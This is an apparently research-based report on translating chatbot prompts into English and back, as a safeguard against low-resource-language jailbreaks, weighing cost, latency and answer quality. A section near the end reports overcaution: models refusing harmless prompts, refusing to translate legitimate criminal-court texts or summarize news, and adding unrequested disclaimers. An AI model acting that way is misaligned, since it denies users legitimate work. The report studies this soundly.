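| Share translated | Google translation, own detector | Google translation and detection | GPT-6 Luna, own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $520 | $12,520 | $7 |
| 10% | $5,200 | $17,200 | $66 |
| 50% | $26,000 | $38,000 | $328 |

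An average is less useful for delay, because most of the wait falls on people whose messages need translating. At Language IO's speeds, with 10% of exchanges translated, the average added delay is about 0.3 seconds. English speakers wait an extra 0.17 seconds for language detection, while everyone else waits about 1.6 seconds longer, or more if the system translates the whole answer at once.

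## How much answer quality is lost by going through English?

Recent models usually answer exam questions and reasoning problems in low-resource languages more accurately when the questions are first translated into English. For well-resourced languages, translation makes almost no difference. There is much less evidence about translating the answer back into the user's language, which can make a correct answer stilted, impolite or wrong. Because few prompts are harmful, translation changes answer quality for far more people than it stops from jailbreaking the model.

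### Where quality changes

A full English pivot, design (c), can change an answer in three ways. The translation into English may lose part of the question, the model may reason better in English than in the user's language, and the return translation may damage a good answer. Only the first two apply to design (b), and none apply to design (a).

*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that helps separate the first two. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages. The answers are numbers, so translating them back cannot affect the score.

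| What ChatGPT worked from | Language of its reasoning | Six high-resource languages (% correct) | Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Same as the question | 65.1 | 27.1 |
| Original question | English | 70.5 | 47.1 |
| Its own English translation | English | 75.9 | 61.5 |
| Google's English translation | English | 74.7 | 72.7 |

In the four lower-resource languages, reasoning in English added 20 points and Google's translation added another 26. ChatGPT could evidently do the mathematics but often misunderstood the question. With Google's translations, these languages scored almost as well as the high-resource ones, so the translations can't have lost much that mattered for the answer.

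*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) found that reasoning in English matched or beat reasoning in the language of the question. Newer models may get this benefit without a translator. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that several recent models almost always wrote their reasoning in English, even when they answered in another language. For such models, a translator can help mainly by making the question easier to understand.

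### Comparisons from 2023 to 2025

Four studies of older models compared translating first with answering directly. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, had XGLM and LLaMA models translate each question into English and then answer it in a separate step. Intrator, Halfon and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Language Barrier*, tested Google's PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on six tasks, including the mathematics problems above. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tested several models, and the table gives their results for GPT-3.5.

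| Models | Translator | Tasks | Languages | Translating first did better | Answering directly did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM and LLaMA, seven sizes | The model itself | 5 | 7 to 15 per task | 27 of 35 model-task averages | 6 of 35 |
| PaLM 2, large version | Google Translate | 6 | 108 | 7 languages | 94 languages |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B | Google Translate | 6 | 24 | 23 of 24 averages | 1 of 24 |
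| GPT-3.5 | Google Translate | 4 | 35 | 23 of 43 language-task pairs | 20 of 43 |

The third row compares translation with step-by-step reasoning in the user's language, and has one average per model, task and language group.

The results conflict partly because the models differ. Google trained PaLM 2 on text in many languages, whereas Llama 2's training text was mostly English. PaLM 2 did better without translation in over 85% of 60 low-resource languages. Translation consistently helped it in only seven languages, all low-resource: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga.

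Which method works better also depends on the task. In the last row, translating first did better in all 10 languages on news summaries and in 9 of 11 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Answering directly did better in 10 of 11 languages on questions whose answer is a phrase from a given passage, and in 8 of 11 on finding names in a text. The last two tasks require the exact words of the original, which may change when an answer goes through English.

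Mondshine and colleagues recommend translating only part of the prompt, for example the instruction but not the passage. The best combination usually beat translating everything or nothing, but they picked it after testing up to 24 combinations per language, which inflates the result. In a safety pipeline, partial translation would also create the same weakness as leaving quotations untranslated.

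Intrator and colleagues scored open-ended answers both in the user's language and in English, which gives a rough idea of how much the return translation lowers quality. On one set of questions about a passage, PaLM 2's direct answers scored 7.2 points higher than its answers through English when both were compared in the user's language. The gap was 3.6 points when they were compared in English, where the answers through English needed no return translation. On news summaries the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 1.2, but on a third dataset it grew from 2.0 to 3.3. Scoring in English also requires translating the direct answers, so some of the change comes from that extra translation.

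These scores count words shared with a reference answer, so they are a weak measure of whether a user would like the result. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly, using real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in ten languages, usually 100 per language. They translated the answers back into the user's language and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 10. For Llama 2, the translated answers got the higher score more often in every language. For ChatGPT, direct answers scored higher more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and the results in lower-resource languages were mixed.

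### What newer models gain from translation

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The main test uses multiple-choice exam questions, with translations written by a language model. The table gives DeepSeek's results, and its last two columns show how often only one of the two approaches got the answer right.

| Language | Direct (% correct) | Translated first (% correct) | Only translation right (%) | Only direct right (%) |
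|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Indonesian | 85.3 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 33.8 | 11.2 |

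Translation raised scores by 7 to 23 points in the three low-resource languages and by at most 3 in the others, apart from Korean. Wu and colleagues suggest that Korean had a larger gain because the model was trained on too little Korean. This seems unlikely, because a Korean prompt for step-by-step reasoning scored 77.6% in the same paper. The basic Korean prompt probably produced answers in a form the scoring program could not read. Without Korean, the average gain falls from 9 points to 5.

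The last column shows that translation also turns correct answers into wrong ones. For every 100 Yoruba questions, it corrected 34 answers but made 11 correct ones wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that guesses will sometimes be right on one attempt and wrong on the other.

Even poor translations helped. In the worst-translated tenth of the questions, translation raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 14 points, more than its average gain. Most of these questions were in low-resource languages, and DeepSeek understood the originals even less well than the flawed translations.

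*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested models on checking claims against evidence. Machine-translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5% and a Qwen model's from 34.2% to 42.6%. In Greek, Llama rose from 24.7% to 64.2% and Qwen from 46.8% to 51.1%. Llama scored 80% on English claims, so translation closed only about half of its gap in Romanian. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to lost context and oversimplified wording.

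These newer tests use multiple-choice questions, short answers and labels, so they leave the return translation of longer answers untested.

### How to score the return translation

For a low-resource language, translating from English is usually harder than translating into English, because the translator has to produce text in a language that was rare in its training data. Researchers score translations from English in three main ways.

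chrF compares a translation with a human reference, letter by letter. It counts the short runs of characters that the two share, typically one to six characters long, and combines precision P (the share of the translation's runs that appear in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's runs that appear in the translation):

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where β is usually 2, which gives recall more weight. Suppose the reference has the Swahili word "vitabu" (books) and the translator writes "kitabu" (book). As whole words they don't match at all, but three of their four three-letter runs do, so P and R are both 0.75 for runs of that length. This is fairer to languages that build words from many small parts, although it also gives a high score to a translation that got the number of books wrong.

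COMET is a neural model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It can recognize a good translation that uses different words from the reference, but only if it has learned something about the language. The third method is human rating, in which bilingual speakers either score the translation as a whole or mark each error and its severity. MQM, a common error-marking scheme, deducts points for each error, and reviewers generally consider a text that scores above 80 fit for use.

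In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), the highest BLEU score on 2,500 sentences was 15.8 out of 100 for Hausa, from a Claude model, and 7.2 for Fongbe, from a Gemini model. In Hausa, Claude also had the highest COMET score, at 0.597, just ahead of GPT-4o at 0.587 and Gemini at 0.584, but human evaluators preferred GPT-4o. In Fongbe, Qwen2.5 7B had the highest COMET score, but it scored only 0.5 on BLEU and 5.3 out of 100 on a variant of chrF. Almost nothing in its output matched the references, so COMET is no guide to translation quality in Fongbe.

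Language models are also less reliable at judging text in low-resource languages. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) reports that its automated check was less reliable in Tigrinya and Dzongkha, and that texts in these languages had to be translated back into English to be checked. An operator therefore needs native speakers to check whether answers are translated well from English into such a language.

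### Translationese

Even an accurate translation can carry traces of the original language, such as English word order, idioms translated word for word, and a narrower range of vocabulary. These traces are called translationese. Readers can usually follow the text, but it sounds foreign.

English also leaves out things that other languages have to express. Hindi, for example, has an intimate "you" ("tu"), a familiar one ("tum") and a respectful one ("aap"). The English answer contains only "you", which doesn't show the translator which form to use for the user. If the translator handles each sentence separately, it may switch between forms, or use two different terms for the same medical or legal concept.

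A measurement by Liu and colleagues may reflect such differences. They had Qwen1.5 72B, a Chinese model, summarize Chinese news articles either directly or through English. The direct summaries scored 41.3 for word overlap with the human summary, while those Google translated back from English scored 31.3. For Yi 34B, another Chinese model, the scores were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 36.3. Good alternative wording can lower the score just as unnatural wording can, so the ten-point drop is only weak evidence of translationese.

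No published study seems to have asked native speakers to compare translated chatbot answers with answers written directly in their language for naturalness, politeness, terminology or formatting. Automatic scores such as chrF would miss some serious faults. If a translator changes the straight quotation marks in a line of code to curly ones, the code stops working, but the chrF score barely changes.

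### How errors compound over two translations

Suppose a Hindi-speaking woman writes "Main bahut thak gayi hoon", where "gayi" is a feminine form. The English translation, "I am very tired", no longer shows that the writer is a woman. The model replies "If you are tired, go to bed earlier", and the translator renders "If you are tired" as "Agar aap thak gaye hain", with the masculine "gaye". The answer then addresses a woman as a man, even though each translation is correct on its own.

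Some errors cancel out instead. Swahili doesn't distinguish "he" from "she", so a wrong guess in the English disappears again in the Swahili answer.

For errors that don't cancel, and that occur independently, the share of good answers is

good answers = p_in · q · p_out

where p_in is the share of questions that survive translation into English, q is the share of those that the model answers well, and p_out is the share of good answers that survive the return translation. With values of 95%, 85% and 90%, 73% of answers are good. No single stage looks bad, but more than a quarter of users get a poor answer.

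DeepSeek's exam results indicate how good the return translation would have to be. In Swahili, the model got 79.2% correct through English, a figure that already includes both p_in and q, and 71.7% when it answered directly. The pivot would stay ahead only if the return translation preserved more than 91% of the correct answers. The same calculation gives 63% for Yoruba, 90% for Sinhala, 96% for Bengali and 98% for Hindi. These thresholds assume that exam accuracy is a fair measure of the quality of written answers. They are also a little strict, because the model's own Yoruba or Sinhala may be poor too.

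Longer answers are more likely to contain a translation error. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being translated back correctly, a 20-sentence answer has a 67% chance of having no translation errors.

Skorobogat and colleagues measured the combined loss with round-trip translation. Their 200 English texts include research abstracts, slang and passages that depend on politeness or implied meaning. An automated judge compared the final English with the original on the MQM scale. Leading open models scored above 88 when the texts went through high-resource languages but below 50 for low-resource ones. Some texts passed through several languages before returning to English, so a pipeline with only two translations should lose less. The researchers also found that models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of repairing it when told to translate faithfully, so the return translation is unlikely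 to fix awkward phrasing from the first. Repeated translation also caused a large loss in earlier tests on mathematics problems.

In a separate comparison, the round-trip scores of six open models closely matched users' rankings of those models (a correlation of 0.94). That comparison covered seven well-resourced languages, so it doesn't show how closely the scores match users' opinions in Zulu or Yoruba.

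### Are harmless requests refused more often after translation?

A pipeline that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse more harmless ones. There is little direct evidence, and it comes from translating out of English rather than into it. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful comments in neutral language, a harmless task with offensive material. They counted unwanted moral advice as a refusal. The models refused requests in English more often than requests in most of the other five languages. When the researchers translated English comments into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back, the refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1%.

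A translate-first pipeline does the reverse, so it could increase refusals for a moderator working in Chinese or Korean. But all five languages are well-resourced, and the task is unusual because every request contains hate speech.

Models sometimes refuse ordinary questions more often in low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused 0.06% and none overall, so translation could hardly reduce their refusals.

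Models also refuse harmless prompts more often in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused an average of 9.9% of harmless prompts across six low-resource languages but 6.5% when Yoruba was excluded, which implies a rate of about 27% in Yoruba. Akinode and colleagues, who included 100 harmless prompts in TukaBench, point out that such a refusal can mean the model did not understand the prompt. If that explains the Yoruba refusals, translating the prompts into English should reduce them. Earlier studies reviewed in *PowerBench* (2026) had mixed results. One found no clear difference between English and African languages in how often models refused harmless prompts. In another, one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili.

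The choice of model probably matters more than the language. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones, then averaged the refusal rate over up to 60 languages. GPT-OSS 20B refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts, while Qwen3.5 27B refused 3.5%, although both almost never answered the harmful versions. The rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed that a prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

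A general model used as the translator can also refuse to translate legitimate text. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) asked models to translate criminal-court texts between German, French, Italian and English. Llama and GPT-OSS refused some of them, and Llama, Apertus and Gemma sometimes added disclaimers. In a translation pipeline, such a disclaimer could reach the chat model as if the user had written it.

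Self-translation, design (d), has a similar risk. When Liu and colleagues told ChatGPT to restate each task in English and solve it step by step, it refused to summarize 26.4% of the news articles. This pattern did not appear with the other prompts, including those that used a separate translator. A guard can also block a harmless message because of a translation error, as X-Guard often did.

### Which requests lose and which gain

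Translating a request into English improves the answer most when the correct answer is the same in every language and the model understands the user's language poorly. This is the case for mathematics, exam questions and everyday reasoning in Swahili or Yoruba. On a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, for example, translation raised DeepSeek's accuracy in Swahili from 87.4% to 91.8%.

Translation has a less predictable effect on questions about local culture. Liu and colleagues cite an exam question about a Swahili proverb, whose meaning can be lost in a literal translation. Losing this nuance does little harm to a model that handles the original language poorly. On language and social science exams, translation helped Llama 2 in every language but did not always help ChatGPT, and it hurt both Chinese models on questions in Chinese.

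GPT-4o classified 30% to 74% of the real user requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. The true shares are probably lower, since GPT-4o counted a request to turn a short dialogue into a script merely because it was in Chinese and needed dramatic conflict.

Going through English may change the content of personal advice as well as its wording. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found that advice models wrote in the user's language differed from advice they wrote in English while posing as a native speaker of that language. An operator therefore can't count on restoring a local perspective by telling the model, in the English prompt, to answer as a native speaker of the user's language.

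Creative writing and questions about the language itself probably suffer most, although none of these studies tested them. A poem that rhymes in English will seldom rhyme in Zulu, and a pun rarely works in both languages because it depends on one word having two meanings. Proofreading fails completely, because when a user asks the chatbot to correct the grammar in a Zulu letter, the model receives the letter in English, probably without the mistakes. The model may reply that the grammar is fine, or the user may get back a Zulu letter that the translator wrote.
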